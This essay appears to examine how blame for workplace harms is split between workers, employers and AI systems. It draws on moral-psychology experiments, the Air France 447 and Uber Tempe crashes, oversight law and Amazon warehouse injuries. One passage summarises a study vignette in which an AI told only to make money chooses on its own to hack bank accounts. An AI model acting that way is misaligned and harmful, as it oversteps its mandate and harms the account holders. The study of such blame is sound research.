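We can be too generous with excuses. In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, P. F. Strawson distinguished two ways of excusing someone. We may say that she was pushed, didn't know, or had no choice, and still treat her as a person like ourselves who acted in a bad situation. Or we may say that she can't be reasoned with, and start to manage her instead. "She lifted alone because waiting would have put her in the report" is an excuse of the first kind. "You can't expect packers to think about safety" is of the second kind, and it is an insult even when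 a friend says it. Vallor and Vierkant add that responsible agency is a skill rather than a fixed trait, and that people maintain it through the responses of others. Workers whom nobody ever asks to account for anything lose some of that practice, and probably some of their say in how the work is done.

Firms can misuse the same idea. An employer that gave workers no room for judgement when it set the work rate does not show them respect by appealing to their judgement after an accident. If it wants packers to answer for unsafe lifts, it has to give them the time and authority to refuse them.

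## How public debate casts people as victims or as responsible

Most people who hear about the packer's injury will hear a short version from a colleague, a manager or a journalist. They will form an impression of who did what to whom without asking how much control she had or what her alternatives were. Some psychologists who have studied how such impressions form think that people find it hard to see one person as both a victim and a wrongdoer.

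### Moral typecasting

In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) distinguish moral agents, who do right or wrong, from moral patients, who have right or wrong done to them. A theft needs both an agent, the thief, and a patient, the person who loses property. Most adults can be either, but a person usually has only one of the roles in any single act. Gray and Wegner hypothesize that observers then treat the role as part of the person's character, so someone who acts seems less sensitive to pain, and someone who suffers seems less capable of earning blame or praise. They point out that it is hard to imagine Tiny Tim from *A Christmas Carol* being responsible for much, or to think of Hitler or Gandhi as vulnerable.

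In the first of Gray and Wegner's studies, 69 people looked at pictures of Sam, who pushes a tray of glasses off a table, and Roger, who gets a shard in his leg. Each was either 5 or 25 years old. Participants held Sam less responsible as a child than as an adult, and thought Roger felt more pain as a child. This is weak evidence for typecasting, since small children really are less responsible than adults. Later studies were better tests because they made a person seem more capable of suffering and measured how capable of right and wrong he then seemed, and also did the reverse. Gray and Wegner report that the two perceptions moved in opposite directions.

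*To Escape Blame, Don't Be a Hero*, a 2011 paper by the same two psychologists, found that people blamed a wrongdoer less if they had heard about his past suffering, but hearing about his past good deeds did not reduce the blame. A union that describes the packer's pain may therefore reduce how much people blame her for her neighbour's foot injury, even though her pain has no bearing on whether she should have waited for help.

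Other researchers dispute the theory's claim that people typecast villains as especially capable. *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents* reports six studies in which people saw those who harm others as having less agency, even after controlling for how likeable the harmdoers were. These studies do not directly test the claim that victims seem less responsible, which matters more for injured workers. That claim still needs larger replications, since Gray and Wegner's first two studies had only 69 and 60 participants.

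Being a victim may also protect people from blame less than typecasting suggests. Hafer, Rubel and Drolet (2019) argue in *Experimental evidence of subtle victim blame in the absence of explicit blame* that people avoid openly blaming a victim because it sounds bad, and instead trace the suffering to something the victim could have controlled. Three online studies of US residents supported this. A manager who says "nobody's blaming her, but she did lift it by herself" may be blaming her in this way, but he may also be describing the accident accurately, so the remark alone is weak evidence of blame.

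### When an organisation wants sympathy

Typecasting suggests that companies will have trouble presenting themselves as victims. In an earlier survey that Gray and Wegner describe, people compared the minds of thirteen characters, including a baby, a frog, a robot and God. They thought the robot and God could plan and act but not feel much. Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier found something similar for companies in a 2015 paper, *Corporations Are Cyborgs*. People got angry at companies that did wrong but had little sympathy for companies that were wronged, apparently because they believe that a company can think but cannot feel.

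A deployer whose vendor lied to it may have a just complaint and still get little sympathy. Johnson & Johnson is an exception. In 1982 someone put cyanide into Tylenol capsules in Chicago-area shops and killed seven people. The company was also a victim of the crime, and much of the public came to see it that way. But it also recalled about 31 million bottles and brought the product back in tamper-resistant packaging. Families of the dead argued that it should have made the packaging safer earlier, and it settled with them in 1991. A warehouse that complained about its vendor but left the packing rate unchanged would be unlikely to get the same sympathy.

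An organisation can also direct attention to the software. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* opens with a dispute at Stanford Medical Center in 2020. Many of the center's more than 1,300 resident physicians were treating Covid patients, but the list for the first vaccine doses included only 7 residents, along with some administrators and remote workers. Leaders apologised and attributed the mistake to "very complex algorithms", but the algorithm was a fairly simple set of scoring rules that people had written. Some protesters carried signs saying "We don't trust them" while chanting "Algorithm sucks", so they seem to have blamed both the leaders and the algorithm.

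Joo asked 180 people to divide responsibility for incidents like this one among the AI, its programmers, the company and the government. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much of a mind people saw in the AI went with a share about 4 percentage points larger for the AI and about 3 points smaller for the company. This was a correlation, but Joo followed it with experiments. One version of the vaccine story described the AI as a tall 30-year-old man who liked coffee and *Star Wars* and had a dog. Such details led people to see more of a mind in the AI and to blame it more. A firm that gives its scheduling software a friendly name may shift some blame away from itself without intending to.

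### One injured worker or a rising injury rate

A journalist covering the packer's injury could film her at home in a back brace, or report that injuries at the warehouse have gone up since August, when the software raised the target for heavy goods by a fifth. The political scientist Shanto Iyengar called the first kind of story episodic and the second thematic. In the experiments behind his book *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), he showed people television news stories of one kind or the other. Viewers tended to hold society responsible after thematic reports on poverty, but after reports about a particular poor person they tended to hold that person responsible.

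This should worry campaigners, who often choose a personal story because it moves people. In a 2008 study by Kimberly Gross, participants read a newspaper column against mandatory prison sentences. The version about one prisoner aroused more feeling, but the general version was more persuasive. Neither Gross nor Iyengar studied workplace injuries, though, and poverty comes with old stereotypes about laziness that a back injury may not. A personal story can also include the causes of an injury. If the film shows the packer's scanner counting down while she looks around for help, viewers will see the rate she has to meet.

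Nick Chater and George Loewenstein draw a related distinction between remedies in *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022). Individual-frame (i-frame) remedies help people make better choices within the existing rules, while system-frame (s-frame) remedies change the rules. At the warehouse, a lifting course is an i-frame remedy and a cap on the target is an s-frame one. Both men had worked on i-frame policies for years and came to think this approach had led their field astray. They also argue that companies opposed to regulation promote individual remedies on purpose. One of their examples is BP, which helped to popularise the personal carbon footprint.

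Maitra and colleagues make much the same argument about AI, worrying that talk of users' duties crowds out talk of regulation. They first discuss fans who attacked Taylor Swift over the alleged use of AI in a music video, then the habit of reporting AI's energy use per query, which makes it sound like a matter of personal restraint. They also cite Matej Cíbik's claim that campaigns to abolish slavery achieved more than campaigns to free slaves, because the abolition campaigns directed attention to the law instead of to individual slave owners.

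The climate research behind their argument is more mixed than they suggest. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein found that people who could choose a mild measure, enrolling households in green electricity by default, were less willing to support a carbon tax. But the effect disappeared when the researchers told people how little the mild measure would achieve. Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber reported in 2021 that a focus on personal behaviour rarely reduces support for climate policy and sometimes increases it. A small remedy therefore seems to crowd out support for a larger one when people think the small one is enough. A warehouse that announces a lifting course may well reduce some of the pressure to lower the packing rate, but a union could restore it by publishing the injury figures from before and after the course.

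In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found across three studies with 1,153 people that participants blamed both developers and users heavily for harmful decisions by AI. They blamed both more when the AI system gave a discriminatory reason for its decision, such as a person's race or gender. People can therefore blame the user without excusing the company. Still, participants had as much time as they needed to judge everyone in the story, whereas a two-minute news report may mention only one of them. The argument that blaming one party crowds out blame for another is more plausible for news and politics than for one person's judgment.

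### When a person and an AI make a mistake together

Other experiments ask whether people blame the AI or the human who worked with it. At first sight they contradict each other.

Dong and Bocian (2024) found in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* that people use AI as an excuse, but mainly for themselves. In the second of their three studies, 587 people imagined either themselves or a stranger called Riley dividing $10 with someone else. In one version, the divider took $8 and left $2 after asking an AI adviser whether that split was ethical. Participants then judged the divider on a scale from −50 (very bad) to 50 (very good).

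| | **Judging oneself** | **Judging Riley** |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI had called the split ethical** | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| **The AI had called the split unethical** | −18.2 | −12.9 |

People were easier on themselves than on Riley when the AI had approved the selfish choice, and harder on themselves when it had not. In the third study, with 281 people, participants were more lenient towards someone of their own gender when an AI had approved the choice, but gender made little difference when the person had chosen without an adviser.

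The best-known claim that AI becomes a scapegoat at work comes from the Boston Consulting Group, which studied firms that call their AI agents "employees". Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026), in *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, reported that this label reduced individual accountability for errors by 9 percentage points and raised the AI's share by 8. Rogelberg (2026) covered the study for Fortune in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* and quoted Kropp as saying of AI, "It's just a piece of software."

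The draft paper behind these reports, *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), has a narrower result. In its experiment, 813 managers in personnel and finance had 20 minutes to check five documents that contained deliberate errors. Some read that an AI tool had drafted the documents, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and others that a human called Alex had. They then divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the organisation's leaders and the AI. Over the whole sample, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made no statistically significant difference.

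The 9-point and 8-point shifts appeared only among managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on their charts, 23 percent of those in the initial survey. These managers' own share fell from 51 points to about 42, and the AI's rose from 19 to about 27. They also caught fewer errors and more often asked for someone else to review the documents. This matters for oversight, but "scapegoat" seems too strong a word, because even these managers held themselves more accountable than the AI, and nobody in the experiment had suffered any harm. The group was also small, probably fewer than 200 people across the three versions. Firms that put AI on their charts may differ from others in many ways, although Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern by industry, firm size or the managers' own use of AI.

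In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) found in each of four studies that people assigned more responsibility to a human whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was another human, the reverse of scapegoating the AI. The 1,801 participants read about a team that processed loans at a bank, made up of either two people or one person and an AI. An audit or investigation had found the team at fault, for example for discriminating against applicants, but participants weren't told which member had made the mistake. They then divided responsibility between the two.

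| **Share of responsibility, out of 100** | **Teammate is an AI** | **Teammate is a human** |
|---|---|---|
| **Assigned to oneself** | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| **Assigned to Jo** | 64.1 | 55.1 |

This table largely reconciles the two findings. People assigned 9 or 10 points more to the human when the teammate was an AI, as Nyilasy and colleagues predicted. They also assigned 8 to 10 points less to themselves than to Jo, the kind of favouritism Dong and Bocian describe. Dong and Bocian never gave anyone a human adviser, so they could not have found that an AI is a worse excuse than a colleague.

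The evidence conflicts on whether AI makes people more self-serving or is only one more thing to blame. In Dong and Bocian's third study, people favoured their own side only when an AI was involved, but in the table they favoured themselves about as much with a human teammate as with an AI. Dong and Bocian's result deserves slightly more trust because, unlike Nyilasy and colleagues, they registered their plans in advance. All these experiments used imaginary misdeeds, though, and a loan officer whose job is at risk may be much quicker to blame the AI.

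Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as bound by its instructions and so assume the human made the real decisions. In their second study, this difference in perceived autonomy accounted statistically for a little under half of the effect. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested the idea more directly with a story about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. When the user told it to make money by hacking, people rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user only told it to make money and the AI chose hacking by itself, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. Letting the AI choose the goal as well barely changed the ratings further.

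Firms that use algorithmic management often resemble the second user. The warehouse asks for more parcels per hour, and the software calculates how hard each packer has to work. If people judge the two cases alike, they will tend to blame the software for the pace and partly excuse the firm, even though the firm bought the software to set the pace. A deployer can therefore benefit from saying that "the system" decided. This claim is sometimes true, as when a hidden fault makes the software exceed a limit the firm had set.

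Whom people blame also depends on which parties the question includes. The slider in the bank studies had the human at one end and the machine teammate at the other, so participants could not assign responsibility to the bank, the vendor or the manager who had paired the two. The results show that people hold the human more responsible than the machine, but not that they would blame a loan officer rather than her employer, which would be blame leakage in the full sense. When Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to their story, participants rated the developer as an important cause and gave the user a smaller causal role, but did not reduce the AI's. Mentioning the company may thus protect the user. An accident report with boxes for "operator error" and "equipment fault" but none for "management decision" would have the opposite effect.

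Even the word "AI" somewhat affects whom people hold responsible. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy compared car warning systems that used AI with ones that did not. People thought of both as mere tools but gave a share of the responsibility only to the AI. A firm could thus change who gets blamed for an accident by describing an ordinary spreadsheet formula as AI.

### Asking workers

Workers readily blame management when given the option. In September 2026 TRADESAFE, a company that sells workplace safety equipment, surveyed 514 Americans in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades (Tilo, 2026, *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?*). Each respondent read about a safety procedure that contained a mistake. The procedure was randomly described as written by a person, drafted by AI and reviewed by someone, or drafted by AI and not reviewed.

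| **Who wrote the procedure** | **Blamed company leaders or the safety department** |
|---|---|
| **A person** | 49% |
| **AI, with review** | 39% |
| **AI, without review** | 56% |

When the unreviewed draft led to a serious injury, only 9 percent of respondents blamed the employee who had handled the document. This is almost the opposite of what the bank studies found. The answers respondents could choose from probably explain much of the difference, and the choice of respondents may too. If people are lenient towards their own group, as Dong and Bocian found, workers will tend to be lenient towards an employee and hard on executives. A survey of executives might have different results.

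Having a qualified person review an AI-written safety document is a sensible precaution, and 78 percent of respondents said it would increase their trust in the document. But it also gives people someone else to blame, and the reviewer may be a junior employee with fifty documents to get through. The lower figure for reviewed drafts suggests that a firm could reduce the blame on its leaders by 17 percentage points just by adding a review, whether or not the reviewer has time to do it properly. Respondents already disagreed about how much review takes place. Among company leaders, 74 percent said their firm had AI-written safety documents independently reviewed, compared with 36 percent of frontline workers and 23 percent of safety professionals. Some leaders may know about checks that nobody else sees, but one would expect safety professionals to be doing them.

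TRADESAFE has a commercial interest in making employers worry about safety, so the exact percentages need some caution. The survey question was also about the employee who handled the document, not the worker who got hurt. A direct question about blaming the injured worker would probably still have missed the less explicit blame that Hafer and colleagues describe. A respondent can tick "company leadership" and still think, sometimes correctly, that an experienced mechanic should have noticed that the procedure was wrong. If the document left out the step of cutting the power, a trained electrician had good reason to stop and ask, but a temporary worker on her second day did not.

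### How each frame misleads

Casting the packer as a victim can help her. Gray and Wegner cite older research showing that people help someone who seems to be a victim of circumstances, but not someone who seems responsible for her own trouble. Her supporters therefore have a reason to say that she had no choice. But this claim is false, and making it is risky. If the firm produces a video of an idle colleague two metres away, it will disprove the claim, and people may stop discussing the packing rate. Her supporters would be safer admitting from the start that she had a choice and showing what she would have lost by waiting.

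If typecasting is right, people who see the packer as a victim will find it harder to blame her, but also harder to credit her with judgement. That may help her in a dispute over compensation but hurt her later, when she asks for a say in how the software sets the target. Managers who have heard for weeks that packers are helpless may prefer to consult an ergonomist, and so miss what only the packers could tell them, such as which boxes split and who will not help when asked.

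The responsibility frame avoids this condescension, and it is often fair. Maitra and colleagues cite a finding that nearly half of American workers hide their use of AI to avoid judgement. A clerk who secretly pastes customer records into a chatbot, against a rule she knows and could easily have followed, cannot blame her employer for failing to supervise something it did not know about. Yet the same finding suggests that scolding can backfire, because workers who expect to be shamed for using AI will also hide the errors it makes. A firm that wants to hear about those errors has to make reporting them reasonably safe.

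The greater danger is that people apply the responsibility frame only to whoever appears in the story. It is easier to film a packer at work than the meeting where someone raised the target by a fifth, and by the time of the accident nobody may remember who was there. The people with the most control can then escape blame simply because nobody mentions them. The remedy is to ask how much control the executive and the packer each had, and what else each could have done.

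## Blaming the worker nearest to the system

After an accident involving AI, the easiest person to blame is often a worker hired to watch the system, because she was there and didn't step in when it was her job to. Sometimes she deserves the blame. In other cases she had little chance of preventing the accident, and blaming her draws attention away from the people who designed the system and her job.

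### Lessons from the cockpit

A car's crumple zone folds in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a human operator can similarly protect a machine by taking the blame for a failure, so that people keep trusting the technology. The idea grew out of Elish and Tim Hwang's history of autopilot lawsuits. As autopilots took over more of the flying, courts still held the pilot responsible for all of it.

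The 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic, which killed all 228 people aboard, shows how this happens. First, control moves to the system. The Airbus's computers did most of the flying, and in normal conditions they overrode any pilot input that would stall the plane. Second, the airline keeps people on board to supervise. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers in Airbus planes, where pilots monitor more than they fly.

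Third, the supervisors lose the readiness they need. When ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly without stall protection. One pilot pulled the nose up, which is the wrong response to a stall. The nose rose so high that the computer rejected its own readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

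Fourth, people record the failure as human error. French investigators listed the sensors, the cockpit's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, but American news outlets led with the pilots. The rules for certifying autopilots also favor blaming the pilot. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a handover that goes wrong after that can only count as the pilot's error.

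The pilots did make a basic mistake while still high enough to recover, and Elish accepts that automation has made flying much safer. Her handful of cases can't show how common moral crumple zones are, and she includes a counterexample. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and inquiries had gone on for months before the story became public. Elish concludes that operators are most likely to be blamed straight after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has examined the machine.

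### Why watching is hard

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a clock face and report the occasional jump of twice the usual length. Within about half an hour they were missing noticeably more of these jumps. People also monitor an automated system less carefully when it rarely fails, a problem known as automation complacency.

A better system can therefore get worse supervision. Suppose a machine makes 100 dangerous errors a year and its supervisor catches 90, so 10 get through. An upgrade cuts the errors to 20, but the supervisor now sees so few that she catches only half of them, and 10 still get through. The public is no safer, even though the machine makes a fifth as many errors, and the supervisor's record has fallen from 90 percent of errors caught to 50 percent.

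### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving software, and Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit behind the wheel and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent more than a year on the case. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows what the car's software and Vasquez were each doing in the last six seconds before the crash.

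| **Seconds before impact** | **The software** | **Vasquez** |
|---|---|---|
| **6** | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down |
| **5.6** | Detects Herzberg, but never classifies her as a pedestrian | Is looking down |
| **3.9** | Still fails to predict her path | Is looking down as the car leaves a bend and Herzberg enters a driver's normal field of view |
| **1.2** | Registers an imminent crash and holds off braking for one second | Is looking down |
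| **1** | Is still holding off | Looks up |
| **0.2** | Sounds an alert and begins to slow gently | Is looking at the road |
| **0.02** | Is slowing gently | Starts to steer |

Records from a streaming service showed that Vasquez's account played a television show for the whole trip. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but her account was inconsistent with the tablet's data. Her lawyers later said she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat, according to Newsday (2023). The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

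Uber's software made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them. The software classified Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in turn. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. Engineers had added the one-second delay to stop the car braking hard at false alarms. If hard braking could not prevent a crash, the software would not use it to reduce the impact.

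Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its braking system on. The car missed the pedestrian in 17 and slowed below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

This left Vasquez as almost the only safeguard. Uber put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it cut the crew to one so it could run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's. In the year before the crash, Uber caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. Because it checked so rarely, Uber should have expected that other operators were breaking the policy too.

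The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency; Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. The agency says it does not assign blame, so its ranking of causes shouldn't be read as a ranking of blame. Either an attentive operator or Volvo's automatic braking system would probably have saved Herzberg.

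In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, lawyer Nanda Min Htin presents the streaming as an example of attention fading during passive monitoring. This is only partly convincing, because Vasquez put her phone in place before she left the garage, and the show was playing before the car reached a public road. Complacency better explains why streaming seemed safe to her, since she had completed that route in autonomous mode 73 times.

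### Shared fault, unequal consequences

Soon after the crash, Elish notes, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault" and that the driver could face charges. The county prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to another county. In March 2019 that county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and sent the case back. Her office gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). The NTSB's final report came out eight months later.

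Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, as *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* recounts. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment.

| | **What the NTSB found** | **What followed** |
|---|---|---|
| **Vasquez** | Failed to monitor the road (probable cause) | Lost her job; three years' supervised probation |
| **Uber** | Inadequate safety culture | Settled with Herzberg's family; stopped road tests for nine months and left Arizona; no charges |
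| **Arizona** | Insufficient oversight of testing | Recommendations from the NTSB |
| **Herzberg** | Crossed outside a crosswalk | Died |

Uber also faced consequences, including the settlement and the end of its Arizona testing (Fortune, 2019), and a company can't serve probation in the way a person can. Vasquez's sentence was not severe for a case that began as a homicide charge. But the only criminal penalty fell on the least powerful person involved. Polk's office did not explain its decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence or the law prevented it from charging the company.

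At the sentencing, a prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. That was closer to the truth when there were two people in the car. After Uber removed the second person, the operator also had to record unusual events on the tablet, which meant looking away from the road. Vasquez wasn't doing this when the car hit Herzberg, so the extra task does not excuse her, but it does count against whoever combined the two jobs.

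Vasquez therefore doesn't fit the idea of a moral crumple zone well, although people often cite her as an example. She had a brake pedal, a clear view and several weeks of training. She deserved blame, and the unfairness is mainly that others received so little of it.

### Answering for the software's decisions

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI systems they used. It describes an "accountability-authority asymmetry", in which a worker still has to answer for an outcome after some or all of the authority to decide it has moved to the AI.

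This was clearest in banks, where software approved or refused loans and staff had to tell the customers. One banker said that "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Two branch managers described applicants who had gone bankrupt after a medical crisis or a natural disaster. The managers thought the software had misjudged these people, but they had few ways to add the missing facts. The doctors were in a better position because they made the final decision and the AI only made suggestions.

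In the management jobs, workers could often depart from the software's recommendation, but a recruiting director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". A supply chain analyst made the opposite complaint, that colleagues who ignored the system disrupted everyone else's work. That complaint is a fair reason not to treat every override as good judgement.

Lee and colleagues had only 16 interviews and found each arrangement mostly in one industry, so they can't separate the effects of the software's role from those of banking or medicine. Having to explain a decision is also less of a burden than being blamed for it. Long before AI, bank staff had to explain refusals that other people had made. The difference now seems to be that there may be no colleague who can tell them the reason.

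Marta Choroszewicz drew on two and a half years of fieldwork in two Finnish organisations, covering three cases of generative AI tools for administrative and frontline work. She identifies five mechanisms that turn users into moral crumple zones:

- Organisations assume that the user will oversee the tool and be liable for the results.
- They try out immature tools, marketed as "sparring buddies".
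- Users have to learn by trial and error.
- Users can find out little about how the tools were developed.
- The tools make mistakes that sound convincing, so users have to stay constantly on guard.

All of these exist before anything goes wrong. The last resembles the cockpit problem, except that the office worker gets no alarm. An ethnography like this can show how users come to bear the burden, but not how often it leads to unfair punishment.

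In an IBM survey of 8,800 employees, described in Canadian HR Reporter's *It was the AI, not me* (2026), 43 percent said they take the blame when AI goes wrong. Some of them may have been at fault, so the figure doesn't show how many were blamed unfairly.

*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) looks beyond the worker to the design of the system. It uses a language model to compare the AI systems in news reports of workplace incidents with the kind of system workers said they wanted for the same tasks. A mismatch, such as an imaginative system where workers wanted a practical one, contributed to 83 percent of the incidents. The paper attributes 74 percent of the mismatched tasks to developers, but it bases this on what 197 developers said they would prefer to build and doesn't establish what the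 makers of the actual systems intended. The result is a good reason to examine a system's design after an incident, but it is weak evidence against any particular vendor.

### When the worker should have checked

Some people accept a duty to check as part of their profession. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The judge saw nothing wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must check that their filings are accurate. The lawyers made matters worse by standing by the cases after the airline's lawyers couldn't find them.

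The duty extends to the people in charge. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised that how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, and that managing lawyers must set clear policies on AI. A partner who gives a junior lawyer an hour to check a hundred citations should expect some errors to remain.

Employers outside the professions can reasonably expect care too. Vanessa Lapointe, an employment lawyer interviewed by Canadian HR Reporter, says employers should treat AI as an ordinary work tool. In her view, discipline is appropriate if an employee who knows the policy copies unchecked output into a message to a client or enters confidential information into a chatbot. The case is different if the employee followed the policy and checked the output, but a mistake still got through. Lapointe adds that discipline is harder to justify if the employer has set no rules and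 given no training.

### A test for fair blame

The usual conditions for blame are control, knowledge and a reasonable alternative. For someone supervising AI, this means asking whether she had time to check, whether anyone had trained her to recognise the system's mistakes, whether she could see the information she needed to spot this one, and whether she could override the system without unreasonable consequences for herself.

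Suppose a benefits office gives a caseworker 60 AI-written summaries and an hour to approve them. Checking one against the full file takes ten minutes, so she can properly check only six. If she approves a serious error in one of the other 54, her signature is evidence of little except that she followed instructions.

| | **Time** | **Training** | **Information** | **Power to override** |
|---|---|---|---|---|
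| **The lawyers in *Mata*** | Enough to look up the cases | Qualified lawyers | Court records | Complete |
| **Vasquez** | Two to four seconds, during a long passive watch | Three weeks, then refresher classes | Clear view of the road, but almost no warning | Steering wheel and brakes |
| **The caseworker** | One minute per summary | Knows the common errors | Full files, which she has no time to read | Can reject any summary |

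One missing condition can be enough to excuse someone, so the four answers can't simply be added into a score. The caseworker's power to reject a summary is little use if she can't read the file. The bank staff lacked both information and power, so extra time would not have helped them much. But the caseworker would still be to blame for hiding the problem if she told her manager that she had checked all 60 files when she hadn't.

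Vasquez comes out as blameworthy on all four counts, though her case shows a problem with the first. Two seconds may be enough for a driver who is already paying attention, but the job also required her to keep paying attention for hours. A fair test has to account for whether an ordinary careful person could do that.

An employer can test whether the worker or the job is at fault by planting errors. Airport security agencies do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures and counting how many their screeners catch. If the benefits office planted errors and most of its caseworkers missed them, the fault would lie in the design of the job, but if only one caseworker in twelve missed them, that person would need to explain why.

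### When the law requires a human

Legislators often respond to risky AI by requiring a person to oversee it, as the EU's AI Act of 2024 does for systems it classes as high-risk. Htin argues that such laws ensure a human is present but not that the human can do anything useful, and so create a "liability sponge". One of his examples is a social worker who uses software to predict which children are in danger. People will blame her for ignoring the data if she overrides the software and a child dies, or for enforcing its bias if she follows it and it discriminates. Similarly, a hospital may ask a doctor to verify a tumour that software detected from patterns no human can see.

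This is a little unfair to the AI Act, which says that overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard or reverse its output. It also tells deployers to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements cover most of the test above. But the act sets no minimum time for a review, and a busy office will probably cut review time first.

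An oversight requirement, used well, protects both the people affected by a decision and the employee who reviews it. A loan applicant bankrupted by hospital bills gets a hearing from someone who can reverse the refusal, and the employee gets a legal reason to insist on proper training. If the requirement is used badly, the employee merely signs off on the system's decisions. The signature may not save the firm much money, since employers usually have to pay for mistakes that employees make in the course of their work, but it lets managers discipline the employee and reporters name them when something goes wrong.

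Real oversight usually takes extra time, staff or equipment. Htin suggests making a judge write down her reasoning before she sees the software's risk score, which slows her down but makes her less likely to defer to the score. He also wants operators to practise on failing systems. When Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car, left Volvo's emergency brakes on and installed a camera that sent an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. It also cut the top speed from 45 mph to 25. Uber could have taken most of these precautions before Herzberg's death, although its engineers first had to stop the radars interfering with each other.

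## Injuries at Amazon: the pace of work or the worker's body

Back injuries in a warehouse are rarely as easy to explain as the Tempe crash, where investigators could reconstruct the last six seconds before the test car hit Elaine Herzberg. A picker, who takes items off shelves to fill orders, may have been hurt by lifting something badly once or by reaching and turning half a million times in a year, or may have come to the job with a weak disc. Finding the likely cause requires comparing many workers, and the employer holds most of the records.

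At Amazon, two teams of analysts looked at those records and disagreed. One concluded that a faster pace of work injured people, while the other suggested that some workers were more prone to injury than others. People tend to treat this as a dispute about responsibility too. If the pace caused the injuries, Amazon should slow the work down, and if the workers' bodies did, Amazon seems not to be responsible.

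Most of what outsiders know about the disagreement comes from *The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee. The staff wrote it under the committee's chairman, Bernie Sanders, a frequent critic of Amazon according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*. Amazon told GeekWire that the report came from Sanders, not the committee.

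Nearly 500 workers came forward, and committee staff interviewed 135 people. The workers' accounts come from people who chose to speak, and Amazon objects that they are anonymous, unverified and from a tiny fraction of its more than 800,000 workers. Amazon's internal studies are better evidence because its own employees wrote them, but committee staff saw only some of them. Amazon supplied 285 documents but no emails. *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, a news article on Sanders's website, reports that, according to staffers, political obstacles kept them from using a subpoena.

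### How software sets the pace

At Amazon's robotics warehouses, workers stand at stations while low, flat robots carry tall shelves to them. The Senate HELP Committee describes three measures of the workers' speed.

- **Rate** is the number of items a worker handles per hour. Pickers reported expected rates of up to 450. Workers at a machine that seals small packages reported 600, or one every six seconds.
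- **Takt time** is the average gap between one scan and the next. One worker had to average 13 seconds or less, and the clock kept running while he stretched, used the toilet or dealt with a broken machine.
- **Idle time** is time when the station records no work. One employee explained 48 idle minutes as several trips to the toilet in a warehouse of a million square feet. A manager excused 14 of them and gave a written warning for the other 34.

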